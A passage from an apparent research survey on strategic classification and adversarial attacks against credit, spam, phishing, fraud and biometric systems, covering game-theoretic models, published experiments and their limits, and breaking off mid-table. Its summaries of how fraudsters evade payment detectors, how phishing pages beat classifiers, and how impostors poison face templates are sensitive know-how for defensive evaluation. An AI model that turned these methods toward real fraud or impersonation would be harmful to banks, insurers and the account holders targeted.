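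That assumes all the applicants move. An applicant at 11 who doesn't know how to raise the score, can't afford to, or thinks it dishonest would pass with a threshold of 10 but fails with a threshold of 12. Suppose a quarter of applicants in every band never move. A threshold of 10 then produces 150 misses, and a threshold of 12 produces 50 false alarms. If three-quarters never move, a threshold of 10 produces 50 misses, and a threshold of 12 produces 150 false alarms. When both errors are equally bad, raising the threshold helps in this example only if more than half of the applicants would move.

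With several features, finding the best rule is NP-hard for general costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can find even a locally best rule in every case, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Hardt and colleagues avoid this difficulty for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each combination of feature values has a cost level, and a move costs the increase in level, or nothing if the level falls. People can then move between combinations at the same level for free, so the institution loses nothing by setting a threshold on the level, and only has to learn from data where to put it. If the level is a weighted sum of the features, the best rule weights each feature by what it costs to raise, regardless of how well it predicts the outcome. This depends on the strong assumption that an applicant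 can offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another.

### Gaming and real improvement

In the example, moving was gaming because it changed an applicant's score but not the chance of repayment. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans open credit lines just to raise their scores. Paying off a debt can also raise a score, but it is a real improvement if it makes the borrower more likely to repay the next loan.

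The distinction can reverse the lender's best choice. Suppose that applicants who raise their scores to 10 really become people who repay. A threshold of 10 then produces no errors, because the 200 applicants between 8 and 10 turn into good borrowers. At a threshold of 12, those 200 no longer find the effort worthwhile, so the lender loses them as customers, and another 200 put effort into improvements that the lender didn't need.

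The distinction between real and faked changes hardly matters for spammers or impostors, because disguised spam is still spam and an impostor can't become the account holder. In credit, however, an applicant can raise the same feature, such as stated income, either by earning more or by lying on the form.

### What stricter rules cost honest people

Milli and colleagues define a rule's social burden as the minimum a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The average includes people who would choose not to spend that amount. In the lending example with gaming, the burden is 0 at a threshold of 10. At a threshold of 12 it is 0.5, because half of the qualified applicants would have to spend an average of 1 and the rest would have to spend nothing.

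"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that an institution cannot become more accurate than the rule that ignores gaming without also increasing the effort qualified people need to be accepted. The proof assumes that it takes more effort for people to change their data to values that indicate a higher probability of being qualified, and no effort to change to values that indicate a lower one. People who change their data then choose the accepted values that take the least effort to reach, so any rule has the same effect as a threshold on the probability of being qualified. Accuracy can improve on the rule that ignores gaming only if this threshold rises, and a higher threshold makes acceptance harder for some qualified people and easier for none.

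The Stackelberg solution is therefore the most accurate of the thresholds worth considering, but it also imposes the greatest burden. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against burden, which will often lead to an intermediate threshold. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually where people need time to learn the rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

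The burden can fall unevenly on groups. One group's qualified members may have lower scores to begin with. For example, grammatical mistakes in a job application may indicate carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language, so a rule that penalises these mistakes underrates qualified non-native speakers. Another group may face higher costs to raise its scores, as do people who have to attract social media followers because they aren't wealthy enough to buy them. Milli and colleagues prove that in both cases, under fairly mild conditions on costs, raising the threshold never narrows the gap in burden and generally widens it.

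In the lending example, suppose one group pays 2 instead of 1 to raise a score by one point. At a threshold of 12, its burden is 1 instead of 0.5. Its qualified members with scores between 10 and 11 also stop raising them, because doing so would cost more than acceptance is worth, and the lender rejects them.

Milli and colleagues looked for this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When every point cost the same to gain, the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the threshold rose, whatever cost per point they tried. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the costs are assumed, and nobody observed what these borrowers spent on raising their scores.

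### Adding a risk of detection

The trade-off between accuracy and burden arises partly because the institution can respond to gaming only by changing its rule. Lenders can also ask for payslips. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the institution choose how often to check each feature and how severely to punish a false claim. For an applicant who is g points short, the price of faking feature j is

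g × c_j / w_j + p_j × Δ

Here c_j is the cost of faking one unit of the feature, w_j is its weight in the score and p_j is the chance of detection. Δ is the difference in value between being accepted and being caught. The applicant fakes the cheapest feature if its price is below both the cost of improving honestly and the value of acceptance.

In their example, an applicant is one point short. Earning a credential would reduce the applicant's payoff by 0.6, inflating income by 0.3 and overstating assets by 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so the difference, Δ, is 2. Checking 5% of claims reduces the expected payoff of each fake by another 0.1, and the applicant still overstates assets, for a total reduction of 0.3. Checking 40% reduces it by another 0.8 instead, and the applicant earns the credential. Detecting only 20% of false asset claims and 15% of false income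 claims is enough to make faking no better for the applicant than earning the credential.

These rates deter someone who has an honest alternative and something to lose, but a fraudster using a stolen identity may have neither. If being caught is no worse than being refused, Δ is 1, and overstating assets remains profitable until the chance of detection reaches 80%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when applicants differ in how much they lose if caught, a uniform checking rate deters those with the most to lose, and the institution may do best to tolerate cheating by the rest because deterring them costs too much.

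Checking applicants' claims allows a lender to keep using a feature that predicts repayment well but is easy to fake. It can also harm honest applicants, because some checks flag true claims as false. In a simplified version of the model, accuracy is highest at the lowest checking rate that stops faking. Checking more often than that only flags more honest people, and at high enough rates they stop applying.

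Rare checks with severe penalties can deter applicants as much as frequent checks with mild ones. For example, a 40% chance of losing 2 units deters an applicant as much as an 80% chance of losing 1. An institution that doesn't bear the harm to people it wrongly accuses will prefer rarer checks and more severe penalties than a planner who counts that harm.

These results assume that applicants know the checking policy and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. If larger lies are easier to detect, an applicant may do better to spread small ones over several features. The results come from proofs and simulations, so they don't show how much checking deters real applicants.

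### When this year's rule changes next year's costs

The models so far treat the cost of changing one's data as fixed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) points out that when US colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

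The model has two stages. In the first year, the institution knows how much it costs applicants to change their data. It also knows the range of second-year costs that each possible rule could lead to, but not which costs will occur. It chooses the first rule to minimise first-year errors plus second-year errors under the worst costs in that range. In the second year, it sees the new costs and chooses a rule again.

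Alhanouti and colleagues tested the method on simulated college applicants, using published distributions of test scores and extracurricular activities. The comparison rule does not account for its effect on future costs. The figures are averages for 100 applicants a year.

| | Anticipates cost changes | Ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
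| Moves by unqualified applicants, both years | 15.7 | 41.1 |
| Moves by qualified applicants, both years | 23.7 | 11.0 |

The institution accepts slightly more errors in the first year because its choice makes gaming harder in the second. Total errors fall by almost a third, but qualified applicants change their data more than twice as often over the two years. They do so much more in the first year and slightly less in the second. At least some of the gain therefore comes with extra effort by people who deserved admission anyway. The gain also depends on how strongly the rule affects how hard it is to change data later. Alhanouti and colleagues chose the strength of this effect themselves, whereas a real college would have to estimate it from past changes in its admission policy.

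### Applicants who misjudge the odds

Real applicants also miscalculate, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* includes three biases in its model of their decisions. People give losses, including the effort of changing their data, more weight than equal gains. They judge their chances from a rough reference point, much as a student may guess an exam mark only to within ten points. They also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

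These biases cause two kinds of error in a rule designed for rational applicants. In the lending example, an applicant at 11 might see the one-point move as too much trouble. The threshold of 12, set to prevent gaming, then shuts out a good borrower who would not have gamed the rule. The paper calls this over-defence. In the opposite case, under-defence, an applicant at 9 is so afraid of rejection that they pay 3 for something worth 2, and the lender accepts someone who will default.

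On a credit dataset, a classifier trained for rational applicants made correct decisions in 76.1% of cases when simulated applicants were rational, but in only 69.5% when they were biased. A classifier trained for biased applicants was correct in 77.0% of cases when applicants were rational and 82.4% when they were biased. On census data used to predict income, however, with rational applicants, it scored 75.3%, compared with 78.5% for the classifier trained for them.

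The simulated applicants had the same general kinds of bias that the new classifier was designed to account for, so the test favours it. An operator could in principle estimate the biases from people's features before and after they change them, but usually sees only what they submit.

### How much to reveal

Hardt and colleagues assume a public rule partly because they think secrecy is unreliable. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies an intermediate policy, in which the operator sometimes withholds an answer, for example by sending a case to manual review, but never gives a false one.

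Suppose a fraud filter accepts payments whose risk score is below a secret threshold and may withhold 30% of its answers, either at random or for the payments closest to the threshold. An adversary who already knows the threshold wants a payment accepted just below it. If the filter withholds answers at random, 70% of such payments get through, so the adversary needs 1.4 attempts on average. Withholding answers near the threshold blocks all of them, provided that the range of scores it covers is at least as wide as the margin in which the adversary has to operate.

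That second policy helps an adversary who is still searching for the threshold, because every withheld answer means the threshold is near. Locating it to within 1% takes about 7 queries, compared with roughly 100 if the operator withholds answers at random and the adversary tests ordinary payments. With a single risk score, a cleverer adversary can avoid needing 100 queries under random withholding by repeatedly halving the range, using only the answers received. Gaikwad proves that the gap between the two policies persists for certain more complicated classifiers and input distributions, but it largely disappears for linear classifiers on well-behaved data.

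Choosing between the two policies at random does not remove the conflict. If the filter picks each with equal probability for every payment, an adversary who knows the threshold needs 2.9 attempts on average. Using the near-threshold policy more often raises that average, but it never makes the threshold harder to learn and can make it easier.

Explanations of decisions have a similar effect. A lender might tell rejected applicants the smallest change that would have got them accepted. This helps people who want to improve, but it also shows exactly where the boundary lies. In tests on seven classification tasks, Gaikwad found that such explanations let an adversary copy a classifier with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used only the decisions.

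A review zone also delays honest people whose scores fall inside it. It resembles raising the cutoff from 10 to 12 in the lending example, except that applicants between the two scores get a manual review instead of a refusal. Anyone who can move their score past the zone is still accepted.

### Credit, account opening and fraud claims

Most of these models assume that the institution knows how costly it is for people to change their data, that people know the decision rule, and that everyone values acceptance equally. Hardt and colleagues tested the first assumption on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They sorted 15 features into three rough cost categories, then simulated spammers whose costs differed from those the classifier assumed. The classifier still outperformed a standard support vector machine, even when the spammers made only small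 changes. Adding the support vector machine's score as another feature, treated as costly to change, often improved accuracy further. Rough cost estimates may therefore be good enough, at least if their errors are no larger than those in the test.

Consumer credit fits the three assumptions fairly well. US credit-score formulas are proprietary, but borrowers know some of what raises a score. A lender can estimate what some changes cost, such as paying off a card, though this is much harder for a person without savings. Acceptance is worth more to someone seeking a larger loan, but the lender can see the amount and adjust the threshold. The main difficulty is telling borrowers who game the score from those who become more creditworthy.

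The assumption of equal benefits fails badly in account opening. An honest customer can usually go to another bank, while a fraudster may need the account to receive stolen money. Suppose, in the lending example, that an account is worth 0.5 to an honest applicant at 11 and 5 to a fraudster at 8. If the bank raises the threshold to 12, the honest applicant leaves rather than spend 1, and the fraudster spends 4 and gets in. The fraudster can also learn the rule by applying repeatedly under different names, whereas most honest customers apply once. Checks that are hard to pass with a false identity are therefore likely to work better than a higher threshold.

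An insurer can see roughly what a claimant who may be committing fraud stands to gain, because the claimant states an amount. The loss either happened or didn't, so nobody can make a false claim true, and an honest claimant can only look for better evidence. Inflating an invoice costs almost nothing apart from the risk of being caught, so the audit model fits better than one based on the cost of changing features. Its weakness here is that it assumes people know how often the insurer checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that when checks are concealed, people respond to the rate they believe in. If an insurer detects 20% of inflated claims but claimants believe it detects 5%, they are deterred only as much as they would be by a 5% rate.

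## Simulated attacks on spam, phishing and fraud classifiers

Game models rely on guesses about prices and payoffs to predict attacks. Designers can also attack their own classifier in the laboratory and measure how much damage each attack does. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) sets out a general procedure for this. The procedure starts from a threat model with the four parts described earlier: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

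### Testing at rising strength

Operators usually retrain a filter only after new spam gets through, and spammers then change their messages again. Biggio and colleagues want designers to simulate this cycle before deploying a classifier.

After writing the threat model, the designer decides what the data will look like under attack. Each class becomes a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs. For spam, the mixture is

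P(x | spam) = s × P(x | altered spam) + (1 − s) × P(x | ordinary spam)

Suppose attackers have altered a share s of the spam. The rest follows the same distribution as the spam the designer has already collected. The distribution of altered spam often has no formula, so the designer simulates examples in whatever way suits the application. To build a test set, a program picks a class for each message, decides at random whether an attacker has altered it, and draws a message of that kind. If the attacker can poison the training data, the designer builds the training set in the same way. The designer then measures the classifier's performance and repeats the test with stronger attacks.

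In the spam experiment, the designer chooses among eight candidate filters, each combining a linear classifier (a support vector machine or logistic regression) with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. Biggio and colleagues took the 20,000 oldest emails from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000.

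In Biggio and colleagues' simulation, the spammer knows the weight of every word and wants to get as much spam delivered as possible. The spammer can add or disguise any word, up to a maximum number per message, but can't change legitimate mail or the training data. The researchers altered every spam message in the test set and gradually raised the word limit. They scored each filter by the share of spam it caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

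Without an attack, the eight filters scored about the same, so a designer could not have chosen between them from ordinary test results. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates, reaching zero once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary did best at every attack strength. A larger vocabulary lets a filter spread its weights over more words, and Lowd and Meek found that spammers needed more words to disguise spam from a filter with evenly spread weights. This can't fully explain the result, because the support vector machine with the same vocabulary did worse.

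The maximum number of changed words limits the attacker, as ε does in adversarial training. Because the experiment covers a range of limits, a designer can add prices and payoffs afterwards. If changing a word costs a spammer 1 unit and a delivered message is worth 20, only the results for up to 20 changed words matter.

In another experiment, ordinary testing favoured the wrong design. A network-intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like, and its designer has to choose how closely it should fit the training examples. The close-fitting version was slightly better on clean data. It fell behind the smoother version once attackers had planted about 1% of the training data, while the smoother version barely changed until they had planted more than 30%. (Biggio and colleagues also applied the procedure to a biometric login.)

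### Training on attacks before they happen

Designers can also train classifiers on simulated attacks. For classifiers that learn only a boundary between classes, such as support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues suggest adding simulated attacks to the training data. Generative classifiers, which learn how the inputs in each class are distributed, can use a model of the attacked data directly. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) proposed the second method in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* and tested it on spam filtering and biometric identity checks. They later called the results encouraging but preliminary.

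Naive Bayes, a generative classifier, can illustrate the idea. Suppose the word "meeting" appears in 40% of legitimate emails and 5% of ordinary spam. Its presence multiplies the odds that a message is legitimate by 8. If the designer assumes spammers add the word to a third of all spam, its expected frequency in spam rises to 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 5%, or about 37%. The word then multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so adding it barely helps a spammer.

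Dalvi and colleagues' filter similarly discounts innocent words, but it uses prices and payoffs to work out which spammers would add them. Setting the share directly avoids guessing the payoffs, but it can't predict when padding stops being profitable. If nobody adds a discounted word, the filter has discarded good evidence and will make more mistakes.

### A contest to evade phishing detectors

A simulated attacker follows strategies its programmer thought of, whereas people can invent their own. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) analyses a 2021 contest, organised by security practitioners, to evade phishing detectors. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to get each one past seven detectors without changing how it looked. They could submit any page to the detectors, which returned the probability that it was phishing. An evasion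 counted if this probability was below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants by number of successful evasions and broke ties in favour of those who had made fewer queries.

The contest lasted 42 days, and four teams achieved all 70 evasions. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes. The winning team used the fewest, 320, while the teams in second, third and fourth place used 343, 608 and 9,982.

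The ranking changes if it also counts people's time. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, made their last submission on day 42. They had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred, they instead used their expertise to change the pages' code. The fourth team appears to have automated its search, which probably took little human effort.

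These are calendar days, and the winners waited to see how others did, so the figures overstate how long they worked. If only a tenth of the days were eight-hour workdays, the winners worked about 58 hours more than the third-placed contestant and used 288 fewer queries, or 12 minutes per query saved. That made sense in a contest that rewarded low query counts, but elsewhere it would make sense only if each query were expensive or risky.

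Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that deployed systems often give outsiders delayed feedback or none, while the contest's detectors returned an exact score. Few laboratory studies deal with either problem. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% never mentioned economics and only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

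### Whether altered pages still deceive people

The contest required each page to keep its appearance, but many other attacks change what the victim sees. Testing only the detector can't show whether people still believe the altered page. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, with two studies of 235 people each.

The researchers first trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and raised false alarms on 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept those that got past it. Each participant judged screenshots of 15 pages, 7 of them legitimate, representing 15 well-known brands. One group saw unaltered phishing pages, and the other saw the altered pages along with real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector.

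| Phishing page | Judged to be phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| New background image | 50% |
| Extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible as typed | 56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| Added typos | 85% |

Only the typos and the real evasive pages made a statistically significant difference. People often recognised an altered page as phishing for reasons unrelated to the alteration. For pages with a new background, only 3 of the 89 explanations that mentioned a feature of the page mentioned the background.

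A few typos were far more likely to expose a phishing page than a new background was, even though they alter the page much less. Limits on how much an altered input may differ from the original, such as the one Benfield and colleagues used, may therefore exclude disguises that work and allow ones that don't.

Adding typos to phishing pages can still be worthwhile for a phisher who has no better disguise. Suppose 1,000 people would visit the pages if no detector intervened. If the pages are unaltered, a detector that catches 98% lets 20 visits through, and about 10 people are fooled. If typos got every page past the detector, about 150 people would be fooled. If a new background got every page past, about 500 would be fooled. Typos drive away more than two-thirds of the people an unaltered page would fool, but the phisher gains more by evading the detector than he loses this way.

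These calculations assume that the disguise always works, but Yuan and colleagues showed participants only pages that had already evaded their detector. They also told participants to expect phishing, and people who aren't looking for it would probably recognise fewer of the pages.

### Fraudsters who can edit only some fields

A fraudster can choose a payment's amount but can't change the cardholder's spending history. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, therefore divide the features of a card payment into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster knows but can't change, and those the fraudster can't see. They also drop the assumption that a fraudster can test the classifier without consequences, because each query is an attempted fraud and a failure can get the card blocked. An altered payment doesn't have to look natural to a person, because investigators see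 only the few most suspicious payments.

Their simulated fraudster learns by trial and error which values get payments accepted. They tested it on synthetic payments against two detectors, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each worked alongside a rule that rejected extreme values. In ordinary tests, both detectors were 89% accurate, and the forest caught 82% of fraud while the network caught 81%.

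When the fraudster controlled only the payment's own features and couldn't see features based on the history of the customer or the payment terminal, 97% of 4,000 attempts got past the neural network and 28% got past the forest. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary fraud. Practice hardly helped the fraudster against it, since 24% of the first 300 attempts had already succeeded. When the fraudster controlled every feature, the success rate against the forest rose from 15% over the first 300 attempts to 75% over all 4,000. The forest's resistance therefore depended largely on features that the fraudster couldn't control.

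On real European card payments from 2013, the forest did much worse. Even when the fraudster couldn't control three-quarters of the features, 64% to 69% of attempts succeeded. However, anonymisation had mixed the original features together, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which of the resulting features the fraudster controlled. The synthetic payments are therefore a better test of partial control, although the detectors didn't retrain during the 4,000 attempts and real ones might.

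In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) simulated attacks on a fraud detector using IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online payments. The fraudster could change only the card type, the email domain and the device, and each change had an estimated price in dollars. The fraudster could see the detector's score for any version of a payment. In some tests, the fraudster used a version only if the gain exceeded the cost by a chosen margin.

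With up to $10 to spend on each payment, the fraudster evaded detection in 45% of cases, averaged over three types of model. The rate rose to 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. The average profit per successful evasion ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These profits exclude the cost of the queries, which Lunghi and colleagues treat as the fraudster's main constraint.

The simplest defence is to ignore every field the fraudster can edit. On the payments data, this made the attack impossible but reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% (guessing would score 50%). In a detector of automated Twitter accounts, it reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so more elaborate defences were not worth trying there.

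When the fields an attacker can edit are too useful to drop, the designer can train the classifier on simulated attacks. Kireev and colleagues compared training against an attacker with a fixed budget to training against one who attacks only when it is profitable. Fixed-budget training protects a $20 payment as heavily as a $2,000 one, while profit-based training concentrates protection where the attacker has most to gain. In tests on home-loan applications, fixed-budget training did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and with some settings it increased their profit. Profit-based training helped against both kinds of attacker. A version that aimed only to prevent very profitable attacks cut their success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

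The designer still has to estimate prices, but Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Setting the bound too low may make the model less accurate. At the $30 budget, fixed-budget training on the payments data reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the three fields was better.

### Records that have to add up

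An altered record can also fail because it is impossible. For a loan of amount L with monthly interest rate r over t months, the monthly instalment is

L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack reduces the amount to $9,000 without reducing the instalment to $298.93, a simple check can reject the record before it reaches the classifier.

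Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *FraudBench* how much this affects test results. They attacked neural networks in three ways. The first ignored the rules, and they discarded invalid records afterwards. The second corrected each record at every step to keep it consistent with a main rule, such as the instalment formula. The third did the same but changed only the fields a real attacker could edit. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs on about 11,800 payments and 26,800 loans.

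| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records corrected during the attack | Records corrected, editable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

The loan model looks almost invulnerable under the first method only because the attack rarely produced valid records. Limiting the attacker to editable fields lowered the count for payments but raised it for loans. Zeng and colleagues explain that the payment model relies mostly on fields the attacker can't control, while the loan model relies on fields borrowers can change. The count for loans may have risen because an attack that changes only editable fields breaks fewer rules.

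Not all of the 2,832 changed decisions would benefit a borrower. The count includes any change of decision, so some may have gone against the applicant. A borrower who changes the decision by asking for less money also receives a smaller loan.

The result for payments seems to contradict Kireev and colleagues, whose fraudster did well on the same dataset with only three editable fields. The attack budget probably explains the difference. Zeng and colleagues let each feature move by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale. Switching card type changes one yes/no feature from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and each change is ten times the limit. Their attacker therefore couldn't make the kind of change that Kireev's fraudster bought for a few dollars. The models and data preparation also differed. Zeng and colleagues say that their budget is a stress test and doesn't represent the monetary cost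 of an attack.

### Putting a money figure on the damage

*FraudBench* counts decisions, but a bank also needs to know how much money it could lose. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) estimates such losses using credit-default data, and only outlines how the method would extend to fraud. The attacker knows all the model's internal parameters (a "white-box" attack) and can change each editable feature by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale.

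Before the attack, the model gave a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter 73.5% of the time. The attack reduced this to 65.8%. The expected loss on the portfolio rose about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 notional units. The expected loss on each loan is the amount owed, times the probability of default, times the share of that amount lost in a default.

If the probabilities come from the model, as the method suggests, the 5% measures a change in the bank's forecast, not what an attacker could steal. The simulated attacker also tries to cause any error, including making good borrowers look risky. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters could obtain a model's parameters on a large scale. However, a real attacker might make much larger changes than the budget allows.

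Adversarial training raised the 65.8% figure only to 66.6%, although it also reduced the expected loss under attack and made the predicted probabilities more accurate. (The paper prints the formula for the best threshold with the two error costs the wrong way round, but Baviskar chose thresholds from measured costs.)

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) examined how much money an attacker has to spend to fool a model by adding a transaction to the end of a customer's history. The attack worked equally well on the dataset tested however small the added amount, because the model relied mainly on the type of transaction. A designer who measured the attack's strength by the money it moved would have greatly overestimated its cost.

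### When the more robust design is worth choosing

Simulated attacks can expose weak points, such as a loan model's reliance on fields that borrowers fill in. They can also rank competing designs, but a ranking holds only for attackers like the simulated one. Lunghi and colleagues consistently found random forests harder to evade than neural networks. Zeng and colleagues, however, tested an attacker that saw only the model's outputs and ignored the rules for valid records. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, a neural network withstood this attack better than XGBoost, which, like random forests, is based on decision trees. When they discarded the invalid records, XGBoost ranked first and the neural network last. This second ranking is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because discarding the invalid records removed most of the attack.

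Choosing between filters requires knowing how often spammers disguise their messages, as well as how the filters rank under attack. Suppose one filter catches 97% of ordinary spam and 20% of disguised spam, and another catches 95% and 60%, with equal false alarms. The second catches more spam overall only if spammers disguise more than about 1 message in 21. Simulation can supply the four detection rates, but the designer has to supply the share of disguised spam, which is s in Biggio and colleagues' mixture. They set s to 1 in the spam experiment to see how bad an attack could be, not because they had observed every spammer disguising messages. Estimating the real share requires records of actual traffic. In such records, Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers mostly used simple tricks such as blurred logos.

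## Biometric impostors in laboratory tests and reported cases

A biometric system enrols a person by measuring a trait such as their fingerprint or face and storing the result as a template. When someone later claims to be that person, a program called a matcher measures the same trait again and scores its similarity to the template. The system accepts scores above a threshold, which has to allow for some variation because two measurements of the same finger always differ a little.

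When someone opens an account remotely, the service has no biometric template for them yet, so it compares a selfie or live video with the photo on their identity document. It must also check that the document is genuine.

Biometric traits aren't secrets. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on objects they touch, and high-resolution cameras can capture an iris. Many systems therefore add a liveness test, a second classifier that decides whether the sensor is measuring a living person or an object. A passive liveness test only analyses the images, while an active one also asks the person to do something, such as turn their head.

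An impostor can attack a biometric system in several places. A presentation attack shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask, a printed photo or an artificial fingerprint. An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false images into the system. If the system automatically updates its stored template, an impostor may be able to corrupt it. When accounts are opened remotely, an impostor can also forge the identity document.

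### Faking one trait out of two

Many designers believed that a system using both face and fingerprint would force an impostor to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this belief with the same evaluation procedure they had used on spam filters. They used matching scores that NIST had published for 517 people, with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person for each trait. They trained the system on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

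The system accepts a person if this ratio is above a threshold:

P(face score, fingerprint score | genuine) / P(face score, fingerprint score | impostor)

Biggio and colleagues treated the two scores as independent within each class, so the ratio is a face ratio multiplied by a fingerprint ratio.

Making fake fingers and faces takes a lot of work, so the researchers simulated perfect ones. They replaced the impostor's score for the faked trait with a randomly chosen victim's genuine score and left the impostor's score for the other trait unchanged. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors who faked nothing, 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face, and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

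A system that combines fingerprint and face scores can accept an impostor who fakes only the fingerprint. In an invented example, a certain high fingerprint score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and a certain low face score is 100 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The combined ratio is 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100, so a system with a threshold of 50 accepts the impostor. The fingerprint score counts for more because the impostors in the training data all used their own fingers and almost never scored well. The face score counts for less because genuine users sometimes get low scores too, for example in bad light.

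The designer can correct for this as with the word "meeting" in the spam example. If the designer assumes that 1% of impostors bring a perfect fingerprint copy, the fingerprint ratio falls from 10,000 to about 99 and the combined ratio falls to about 1. The system then refuses the impostor, but it also refuses genuine users with the same low face score.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of what a copy is worth. If access to an account brings in $1,000, an impostor who fakes nothing breaks even if each attempt costs $1. The break-even cost rises to $100 with a perfect copy of the face and $700 with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. These figures are upper limits because, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, real copies usually score lower than the original, and because the simulated system had no liveness test.

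### Templates that drift towards the impostor

Faces change with age, so some systems update their templates with images from successful logins. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes how an impostor could poison such a template. In its example, the template is the average of five photos of the owner. A new image replaces the oldest of the five if it resembles the template closely enough to pass a stricter threshold than the one for logging in.

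An impostor can exploit this with a series of fake images that gradually look less like the victim and more like the impostor. Each accepted image changes a fifth of the template. If the victim doesn't log in during this time, none of the original photos are left after five updates. The system eventually accepts the impostor's own face without a fake image.

Roli and colleagues computed the attack that needs the fewest images and showed results for one attacker and one victim. In the more realistic version, the attacker doesn't know the victim's template but has a similar photo of the victim, perhaps from a social network. That attack used 14 images, and an attacker who knew the template needed fewer. In both versions, the system was already likely to accept the attacker's own face halfway through.

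An impostor whose first fake passes the stricter threshold could have logged in with it. Poisoning is therefore worth the extra work only if lasting access is worth much more than a single visit, or if the impostor wants to lock the victim out. In the experiment, the system soon began to refuse the victim, who might then report the problem. Roli and colleagues suggest storing several templates per person to reduce these refusals, but this would also remove a warning sign. NIST allows systems to update templates from login samples, provided they limit the time allowed for it.

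### How laboratories score fakes

The international standard for testing resistance to presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory makes or buys fakes, sorts them into types (the standard calls these "species"), and presents each type to the sensor many times. Three error rates matter most:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the liveness test mistakes for a live person.
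- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the liveness test mistakes for attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that the whole system accepts. These fakes have passed both the liveness test and the matcher.

If a liveness test misses 10% of masks and the matcher accepts 60% of the masks it misses, the APCER is 10% and the IAPAR is 6%.

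These rates depend on the laboratory as well as the system, because a skilled technician makes better masks. Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a group of testing specialists, told NIST that the standard's 2017 edition mainly defined what to report and gave little information on how to run the tests.

The US Department of Homeland Security recently had 6 active and 12 passive liveness detection systems evaluated in one laboratory, which makes the results easier to compare. Three active systems but only one passive system met the department's limit on missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight passive systems met the limit on refusing genuine users. The table shows three of the better results.

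| System | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
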